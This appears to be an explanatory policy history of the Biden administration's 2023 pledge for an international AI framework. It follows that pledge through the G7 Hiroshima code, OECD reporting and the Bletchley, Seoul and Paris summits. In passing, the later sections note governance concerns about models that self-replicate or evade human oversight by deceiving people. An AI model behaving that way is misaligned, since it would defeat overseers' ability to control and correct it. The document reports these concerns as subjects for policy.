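# The Biden White House's 2023 pledge to build an international AI framework with allies

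## What did the White House promise in July 2023?

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden met the leaders of seven American AI companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to voluntary commitments on the safety and security of their products. His administration also pledged that day to work with other governments on international rules for AI. The pledge is one sentence in a fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and officials restated it in different words over the next three months. In October 2023 Biden turned the pledge into an instruction to the Secretary of State. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked that instruction in January 2025.

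### The voluntary commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a longer White House paper from the same day, contains the full text of their eight commitments. Among other things, the companies agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities with the help of outside experts, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

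The commitments were not legally binding, but the White House said the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which would require new laws and enforcement. In an Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

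Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### The pledge and the 20 countries

In the July fact sheet, the White House wrote that it "will work with allies and partners to establish a strong international framework" covering both the development and use of AI. The fact sheet does not define "framework", include a date for one, or specify whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something looser.

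The next sentence is a list of 20 countries that the administration had already consulted. Six of them are the other members of the G7, the group of seven large, rich democracies to which the United States belongs: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The other 14 are outside the G7:

- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
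- in Latin America, Brazil, Chile and Mexico
- in Africa, Kenya and Nigeria
- in the Middle East, Israel and the United Arab Emirates
- in Europe, the Netherlands

China is not among the consulted countries, so a framework among those countries alone would have left out America's main competitor in AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a line-by-line commentary on the fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, CNAS researcher Bill Drexel described the United States and China as the two most advanced AI ecosystems in the world and argued that their differing values would make multilateral cooperation harder.

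The institutions of the European Union are also missing from the list, although it includes four EU member states and EU lawmakers were then negotiating an AI law for all 27. Washington was already working with Brussels on AI, however. Seven weeks earlier, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and European Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager had announced plans for a joint voluntary AI code through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of senior officials from both sides. According to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), Blinken wanted the code open to "all like-minded countries" and Vestager expected a draft within weeks.

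It is not publicly known what the administration told the 20 governments or how they responded. There appears to be no published agenda, summary or list of changes that any of them requested. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller could report only that the White House had consulted "a number of countries". In July, the administration said it had consulted the 20 "on the voluntary commitments", which could mean only that it had shown them a draft. In the second fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said it had consulted the same 20 "in developing these commitments", which suggests that foreign governments had some influence on the text. Published sources don't show which description is more accurate. In both fact sheets, the White House described consultations about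 the company commitments and did not claim to have discussed the design of an international framework with the 20.

Michael Depp, another researcher at CNAS, found it "conspicuous" that none of the consulted governments had moved to issue similar commitments. He was writing on 24 July, three days after the announcement, so this is weak evidence about what the consultations would lead to, but it does suggest that the administration had not arranged for partners to act at the same time.

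### The four forums

In its fact sheet, the White House named four places where the international work was happening. One was the Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on advanced AI under Japan's presidency, which the White House called "a critical forum for developing shared principles". The others were the United Kingdom's planned summit on AI safety, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments chaired by India), and the United Nations.

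The administration wanted the company commitments to "support and complement" the work of Japan, Britain and India, but the fact sheet mentioned only that American officials were "discussing AI" with member states at the UN. By September, the corresponding passage no longer mentioned the UN.

Noah Greene of CNAS thought intergovernmental organisations were useful for getting governments used to an issue, but too slow to produce serious international standards for developing and testing AI. Greene cited the lack of progress in the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, and suggested that American diplomats might achieve more in bilateral talks, for example with Britain or China. Greene also noted that the White House, unlike others, had not called for a new international body to regulate AI. The administration did pursue some bilateral work with countries on its list. The United States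 and Singapore announced a working group on AI governance in the White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023), dated 12 October. The group would complement the voluntary commitments and "a potential multilateral AI Code of Conduct".

### How the wording changed

The administration never settled on one wording. In the commitments paper, published on the same day as the fact sheet, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". A code of conduct is narrower than a framework, which could include a code along with much else. A code lists practices for those who sign up to it, and it can exist without any institution to run it or any agreement among governments about their own laws.

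Biden gave a third version of the pledge in a speech that afternoon. The White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records him saying that the United States would "lead work" with its allies on "a common international framework". This version replaced "strong" with "common" and covered only the development of AI, not its use. The speech was short and Biden restarted several sentences, so little can be concluded from its exact wording, but the claim to leadership recurs in later documents.

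Blinken and the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, gave the most detailed account of the plan on 24 July in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They wrote that over the coming weeks the United States would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise" the company commitments. G7 action "could inform" common regulatory principles for states, and an international code of conduct that would apply to governments as well as companies and other private actors. The United States would also use the Trade and Technology Council to align domestic approaches with the EU, which gave EU institutions a place in the plan that they lacked in the fact sheet.

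This article adds a mechanism that the fact sheet lacks. American companies would make promises to their own government, the G7 would turn those promises into an international text, and other countries and companies would then adopt it. Blinken and Raimondo also extended the plan to the conduct of governments, but they were more careful about that part. They said the administration would work to "expand and internationalise" the companies' promises, but only that G7 action "could inform" the code and the principles.

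The September fact sheet is the weakest of the statements. In it, the White House wrote that the administration "continues to engage" with allies and partners on the commitments and on AI policy, but did not mention establishing a framework. This wording is better explained as loose drafting, or as caution while the G7 talks were under way, than as a change of policy, because the stronger language returned seven weeks later in a more formal document.

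### The executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. Section 11(a)(ii) directs the Secretary of State to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits. The words "strong" and "framework" also appear in the July fact sheet, but the fact sheet only stated an intention. The order made it the Secretary of State's duty.

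Under the same clause, the Secretary was to build the framework partly by encouraging allies and partners to support voluntary commitments similar to those of the American companies, and to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations". These tasks correspond closely to the two halves of the plan that Blinken and Raimondo had described in July. In section 2(h), a statement of general policy, Biden added that the government would promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". This wording allowed for work with China, which was not on the list of 20 countries.

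Section 11(a)(ii) set no deadline, although other international tasks in section 11 had one. The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days to produce a plan for global work on AI standards, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had the same time to plan international cooperation on protecting critical infrastructure. In July 2024 federal agencies reported that they had finished every 270-day task on time, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). This suggests that agencies were diligent about the tasks with deadlines, but it doesn't show whether the State Department did what section 11(a)(ii) required. No one outside the government could have sued over a failure, because the order's closing provisions rule out any legally enforceable right against the United States.

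Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, through section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That section lists many of Biden's orders and memoranda, and Trump confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives on 17 March. The instruction to the Secretary of State had therefore been in force for just under 15 months. Trump also told senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The list does not include the company commitments, which were promises by private firms. The firms had said the commitments would last until regulation arrived, and did not tie them to who was president.

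### Effort or result

"Will work to establish" can be read as promising either an effort or a result. On the strict reading, the administration promised to negotiate in good faith towards a framework, and would have kept its word even if other governments refused. On the looser reading, it promised a framework, because a government that announces work on a strong framework invites the public to expect one. The grammar favours the strict reading, as does the executive order, which gives the Secretary a duty to "lead efforts". But even on that reading, general talks about AI would not count if nobody in them was trying to build a framework. It is fairest to ask separately whether the administration did the work and whether a framework resulted.

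It is also hard to credit the pledge with the two most important forums, because both were already under way. The G7 leaders ordered the creation of the Hiroshima Process in their communiqué of 20 May 2023, and wanted discussions on generative AI by the end of that year. An extract of the communiqué appears in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Britain announced its summit on 7 June, in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was visiting Biden that day and already urging allies to develop "an international framework". Both forums would presumably have gone ahead without the pledge. The United States took part in the G7 decision and can share the credit for it, but a document from either forum counts towards the July pledge only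 to the extent that American work after July shaped it.

With that in mind, the various statements break down into five parts that can be checked:

- Consultation with the 20 countries. The White House reported this as already done. The names are public and the substance is not.
- Work in the four named forums. Meetings, joint texts and American proposals would be evidence of it.
- An international code for companies. Here the test is whether one exists, how much of the July commitments it contains, and whether companies outside the United States apply it.
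- Common principles for states. A code for companies would not meet this part, which requires governments to agree on how they themselves will regulate AI.
- A framework that is "strong".

Whether the framework counts as "strong" is a matter of judgement, since the administration never defined the word. At home, the White House treated voluntary promises as a first step and wrote that managing the risks of AI would take law and enforcement. By that standard, a voluntary international code would also be only a first step. But Biden's executive order listed voluntary commitments abroad among the means of establishing the framework, so the administration evidently did not think every part of it had to be binding. A reasonable test of strength would be whether anyone checks that companies and governments do what they have agreed to, whether the countries with the most capable AI developers take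 part, and whether the framework can survive a change of government in Washington.

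## Did the G7 code of conduct carry the companies' commitments abroad?

G7 leaders published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. This was 101 days after the companies made their voluntary commitments and the White House said it would work with allies on international rules. The code has a counterpart to each of the eight American commitments, and some passages repeat the American text almost word for word. But it is looser, because it consists of governments' recommendations to AI developers in general, while the July commitments were promises by named companies to their own government. The G7 governments later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, to collect voluntary reports from developers that followed the code.

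### What the G7 took from the commitments

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Eight match the July commitments, in a different order, and three are new.

| July commitment | Action in the code | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Adds nuclear risks, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city |
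| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4. Share information and report incidents | Adds incident reports and information for the public |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | Adds algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after deployment | Adds monitoring for misuse; rewards become optional |
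| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | 7. Mark AI-generated content | Covers content generally, "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Report publicly on abilities and limits | 3. Report publicly on abilities and limits | Adds risks to human rights |
| 7. Research societal risks | 8. Research societal, safety and security risks | Adds disinformation and environmental effects |
| 8. Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | Adds a link to the UN's development goals |
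| None | 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | New |
| None | 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | New as a separate action |
| None | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage data quality | New as a separate action |

The G7 code borrowed some passages from the White House text word for word. In the White House text, companies agreed to examine whether their models could help with cyberattacks, with the caveat that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 kept the caveat, and 27 consecutive words in that passage are the same in both documents. A 20-word passage about detecting insider threats is also identical. Both texts cover the risk that models might "self-replicate" by making copies of themselves, and the G7 added the risk that models might train other models. Under both, a watermark should identify the service or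 model that created the content but need not identify the user.

Most of the code consists of recommendations, but one paragraph begins "Organizations making these commitments". The July text uses a very similar phrase, "companies making this commitment", throughout, which suggests that the drafters were at least partly editing the American document.

The G7 code has a wider scope than the July commitments, with no threshold based on the best models then available. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" from design through to use, and is open to universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars at Japanese universities, think the loose definition probably reflects a wish to keep up with the technology. Under a general prohibition with no equivalent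 in the July text, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. The code does not specify who would decide whether a system had breached this prohibition.

The wording also became weaker. In July the companies "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses. In the code, organisations "are encouraged to consider" helping outsiders to report problems, for example through bounties. The code uses stronger language in a few places, such as a sentence in which organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks "as appropriate". Neither document was legally binding, so the more important difference is who made the promise. Journalists could ask Google or OpenAI whether it had done what it promised the White House. The code has no signatories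 and no procedure for signing it, although the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called on developers to "sign and implement" it.

The code allows "different jurisdictions" to implement its actions in their own ways. The EU could therefore legislate, the United States could rely on voluntary promises, and both could describe their approach as consistent with the code. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, but it also let governments endorse the code without changing their own rules. The G7 presented the actions as interim steps while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" regulation, much as the American companies had made their promises pending new laws.

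### Who shaped the code

The shared passages are good evidence that American work after July influenced the code. Blinken and Raimondo had said they would take the companies' commitments to the G7, and the October code contains them.

Inflection AI, one of the seven original companies, made the same connection in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which described the code as building on the White House commitments and ensuring that they applied "not just in the US but globally". Inflection had an interest in presenting it that way, since a company that has already accepted certain practices benefits when governments ask its foreign rivals to accept them too. The overlap between the texts supports the claim that the code built on the commitments, but the claim that it ensured they applied globally was premature on the day of publication, when no one could know which companies would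 apply the code.

The EU also claimed some credit for the code. In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), von der Leyen said the code reflected "EU values", and the Commission described it as an international complement to the binding AI Act that EU lawmakers were then finishing. The added material on personal data, human rights and risk management fits European priorities, but the text does not show which delegation proposed it.

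Blinken and Vestager had announced an EU-US plan for a voluntary international code before the July commitments. The G7 code resembles what they described, and the United States and the EU both helped negotiate it. It may have replaced their plan, but the code does not mention it. On balance, the United States supplied much of the wording, shared the idea with the EU, and relied on Japan's presidency to bring the members to an agreement.

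### National rules and supporters outside the G7

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with the policies of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found "a high degree of interoperability", meaning that a developer could follow both the code and the national rules without much conflict. They argued that the code could influence practice as "soft law", by guiding corporate governance, serving as a reference in private contracts, or influencing court decisions about liability for harm. Governments could also write it into their own rules. Japan had already gone furthest, by including the related Hiroshima principles in its AI guidelines for business. In the EU, Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw an opportunity to use the codes of practice that accompany the AI Act.

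This is encouraging evidence of compatibility, but the code may fit so many systems partly because it requires so little. Habuka and Socol de la Osa themselves argue that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend shared definitions, stronger risk-management frameworks, ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. If two countries define a high-risk system differently, a developer that follows the same action from the code in both may have to do different things in each. The American example also dates from 2024 and relied partly on Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

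Japan meanwhile recruited supporters beyond the G7. On 2 May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By August 2026 the group had 70 members, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on communications ministry documents. That is far more than the 20 countries the White House consulted in 2023. But governments join voluntarily by supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima Process, so the group's growth is evidence of diplomatic support rather than common regulation.

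### Monitoring by questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. G7 ministers gave the job to the OECD at a meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from outside experts and tested it that summer. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions, and firms specialising in AI auditing and compliance. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and France and Italy had no participants. The OECD then set out to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes and build an online form.

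The Biden administration supported the reporting framework through its design and pilot, but left office 18 days before the framework opened for company reports on 7 February 2025.

The first group of organisations published reports on 22 April 2025. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the Hiroshima Process, lists 17 of them in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, while the Japanese report gives 19. More arrived later, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round.

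*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's own analysis, compares what organisations wrote in 20 of those reports about six areas: risk management, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of global interests. Perset and Fialho Esposito called their findings preliminary. The exercise did show that varied organisations would answer the same questions in public, which makes their practices easier to compare than if each had published a policy in its own format.

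The organisations write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not certify them. If a developer reports that it tests its models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, readers learn that it claims to do so and perhaps which methods it uses. An independent reviewer would need access to the models and internal records to find out whether the tests were demanding, or whether the company would delay a release after a bad result. Reporting is also voluntary, so the reports are a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

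Self-reporting still has some value, because a public answer gives employees, customers and journalists something specific to check later, and regulators can use it to learn what companies already consider feasible. CAIDP welcomed the first reports as "a meaningful step" towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they needed, and urged governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

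The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new questionnaire distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems, and it takes account of AI agents. The OECD wanted to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms, and said in its press release that the changes would extend the framework "beyond large model developers". More than 50 organisations had already pledged to report.

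By 2 October 2026, 31 organisations had published answers to version 2.0, more than in the first round. The count is a poor measure of how far the code has reached the most powerful AI systems. The organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 included a preparatory school, the online fashion retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP.

### Which of the original companies reported

Four of the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments were among the first organisations to report under the framework: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include several of the leading developers of advanced models, so the framework reached the companies that mattered most to the original plan. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to complete version 2.0. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges at the launch, though organisations can submit at any time. Meta and Inflection are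 not on CAIDP's list of first reporters or among the pledges, although Inflection publicly endorsed all 11 actions in 2023.

These companies had already promised the White House most of what is in the code. Some developers that had made no such promise also reported, which is better evidence that the commitments spread abroad. The first group to report included seven large or well-known Japanese firms, among them NEC, NTT and SoftBank, as well as the Canadian telecoms company Telus. France's Mistral, which develops its own advanced models, pledged to use version 2.0. None of this establishes that a company changed its behaviour because of the code, but companies outside the United States did begin reporting against it.

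### What the G7 did next

The code's text appears never to have changed. G7 leaders, including Biden, promised in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Leaders* (2023) to review and update it "as necessary". But the list of official Hiroshima documents that CAIDP reproduces contains no revised code for 2024 or 2025, and in May 2026 G7 ministers praised a revised reporting framework but not a revised code. The OECD has updated the questionnaire to cover AI agents, but the code's actions still date from October 2023.

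The G7's interest had meanwhile shifted towards the economic benefits of AI. Under Canada's presidency in June 2025, leaders launched a roadmap to help businesses adopt AI, and cited the Hiroshima Process as a source of trust. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) commended the revised reporting framework and announced talks on making countries' approaches to AI risk assessment easier to compare. The Trump administration represented the United States by then, so their declaration is some evidence that voluntary reporting could survive the change of government in Washington.

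G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had complied by suspending access for all customers (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). This left America's allies worried about access as well as safety. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use such models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration about them (dpa, *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, 2026).

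The G7 leaders did agree on one paragraph about advanced AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and cyber experts to share more information. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process or the code.

Some members wanted a stronger institution. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 counterparts about a possible "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). France then hosted an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October and published a chair's statement on the security of advanced AI. It covered the risk that unintended behaviour could lead to a loss of human control, which the ministers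 had not mentioned in May. It also called for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents, and listed the reporting framework among existing work governments could use.

That statement listed a new high-level group to coordinate the G7's work only as an option. A chair's statement also carries less weight than a joint declaration, because the chairing country issues it and the other members do not have to adopt it.

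The United States then rejected a French proposal for a joint G7 group to assess risks and share information, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek news report of 5 November that cites Politico. This was consistent with the American position in the G20, a larger group of major economies. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, US officials urged members to avoid AI-specific rules and new regulatory bodies, according to the French-language report *Les USA font pression sur les pays membres du G20*. On 9 November, Canada and other governments issued the Paris Call, a separate declaration on AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

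The Trump administration has accepted voluntary reporting within the G7 while opposing new institutions that might check what companies report. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, when it will have the most influence over whether the group revises the code.

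## What did the Bletchley summit and its successors produce?

The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, starting two days after Biden signed his executive order. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits produced declarations that created no legal duties, a set of safety promises from AI companies, and a network of public bodies that study how to test advanced models. The network still operates with the United States as a member, but the Trump administration has given the American institute a different mission. The administration also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 and did not join another declaration issued in Paris in 2026.

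### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to a joint declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 18 of the 20 countries that the White House had consulted in July. Mexico and New Zealand were missing, though New Zealand joined in October 2024. China, which the White House had not consulted, took part from the start.

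The declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. Governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or developers failed to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government called the agreement a world first.

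In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". Blinken and Raimondo had hoped to get common principles and codes of conduct from the G7. The declaration did not advance that plan, and governments agreed only to "note the relevance" of cooperation on both where appropriate.

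The declaration sets no test that models must pass, no risk level at which developers should stop, and no deadline for national policies. It does not mention military uses of AI. Its most concrete results were a promise to meet again in 2024 and support for an international scientific research network on frontier AI safety. On the second day, participants separately agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK commissioned the report from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

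Some participants wanted to go much further. According to the same UK government summary, several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others raised the idea of presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, or of letting governments test models during training. The chair left these ideas to later summits. The summary does not name the countries that proposed them, so it is unclear whether the American delegation supported any.

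### The safety testing statement

A smaller group of ten countries, the EU, and leading AI companies met on the second day, without China. The nine countries other than the United States were all on the White House's list of 20. The companies included all seven that had made the July commitments, along with France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

The group's statement, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), divides the work between the two sides:

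- Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where a model would be in use, and work towards common methods and eventually standards.
- Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests, and for fixing the weaknesses they found.

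In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The statement itself contains no promise of access for such testing, and it does not specify which tests to run or what should happen if a model fails one.

Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given Britain's new AI safety institute the access it expected. Less than six months had passed since Bletchley, and some companies may not have had a suitable model to test. But the report shows the weakness of letting developers decide when the institute can begin testing.

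### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's opening day, she said the United States would work with allies to apply existing rules to AI and "create new rules and norms", The Washington Times (2023) reported. This was close to the July pledge. Harris also announced a US AI safety institute, which was more tangible.

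The institute would belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking and discrimination by algorithms. It would also share information and research with similar bodies abroad, starting with Britain's.

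On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that set terms for access to their major new models before and after release. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST linked the work to Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. By the end of October, the White House had reported that testing before release had begun.

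The agreements let government scientists test the companies' models, which the July commitments had not guaranteed, since a company could have met its promise of outside testing by hiring private experts. But the agreements covered only two of the seven original companies, and NIST did not claim any power to delay a release.

### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its most detailed result was a new set of company promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 organisations. Each promised to publish a safety framework (a policy for managing severe risks) before the next summit in France.

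In these frameworks, companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they had chosen them. They would check how close their models were to crossing a threshold and describe what they would do if one did. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. The July 2023 commitments included no equivalent promise.

The Seoul text also contains a paragraph of existing best practices that the companies agreed to follow. These are the eight White House commitments in condensed form and in their original order. Seven of the 16 signatories had never made those commitments to the White House:

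- Mistral, from France
- Naver and Samsung Electronics, from South Korea
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Zhipu, from China
- xAI, from the United States

The Seoul commitments are stronger evidence that the American commitments spread abroad than the G7 code of conduct, which has no signatories, because named foreign companies, one of them Chinese, accepted nearly the whole American list. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

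The companies chose their own thresholds, though, which limited the value of their promise to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from every framework would have scored 54%. The assessment found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check later whether it had kept its word. Companies produced the documents they had promised, but most of these documents are poorly suited to holding them to account.

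Governments signed their own texts, which all appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries and the EU that had joined the safety testing statement also signed the Seoul Declaration, in which they promised to support the use of the G7 code and endorsed cooperation between AI safety institutes.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. The signatories included 19 of the 20 countries the White House had consulted, this time with Mexico and New Zealand but without Brazil. China did not sign. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk in some detail: models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

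The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on identifying thresholds, with "the ambition" of having proposals ready before the French summit. This was still the closest the summits came under Biden to common principles for states, because a shared threshold would have given regulators in different countries the same point at which to act.

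### The network of institutes

In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, the same governments stated their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. The United States took charge of turning it into an organisation. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Raimondo launched the network in Seoul, and she and Blinken confirmed its first members that September. Germany and Italy were not among them, although both had signed the annex, and the final place went to Kenya, which had not signed.

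The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. This is probably the clearest case of the State Department doing what Biden's executive order required, because American officials proposed the body, chose its members with their partners and brought them together.

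In their mission statement, which Canada's ISED published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They gave the network no authority over companies or over each other. American officials added, in NIST's launch announcement (2024), the aim of avoiding "a patchwork of global governance" that might hold back innovation.

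The members had already completed a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes when it should rely only on material supplied to it. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently, so two institutes might reach different conclusions about the same model.

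The finding was useful, but the exercise fell far short of the testing that leaders had discussed at Bletchley. Meta had already released the model, and none of the three topics involved a dangerous ability such as helping with a cyberattack.

The network also agreed that risk assessments should meet six criteria, including transparency and reproducibility, and set out a research agenda on AI-generated content. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million towards that research.

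### Paris and the change of government

France held the next summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed its closing statement, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign.

Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the AI industry back, and presented AI as a source of innovation, jobs and national security. Britain had different objections, so the two refusals do not show that the governments shared a policy. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported Britain's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security.

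An American signature probably would not have done much for safety either. On safety, Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, complained that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, although the Seoul commitments had made the Paris summit the deadline for publishing them.

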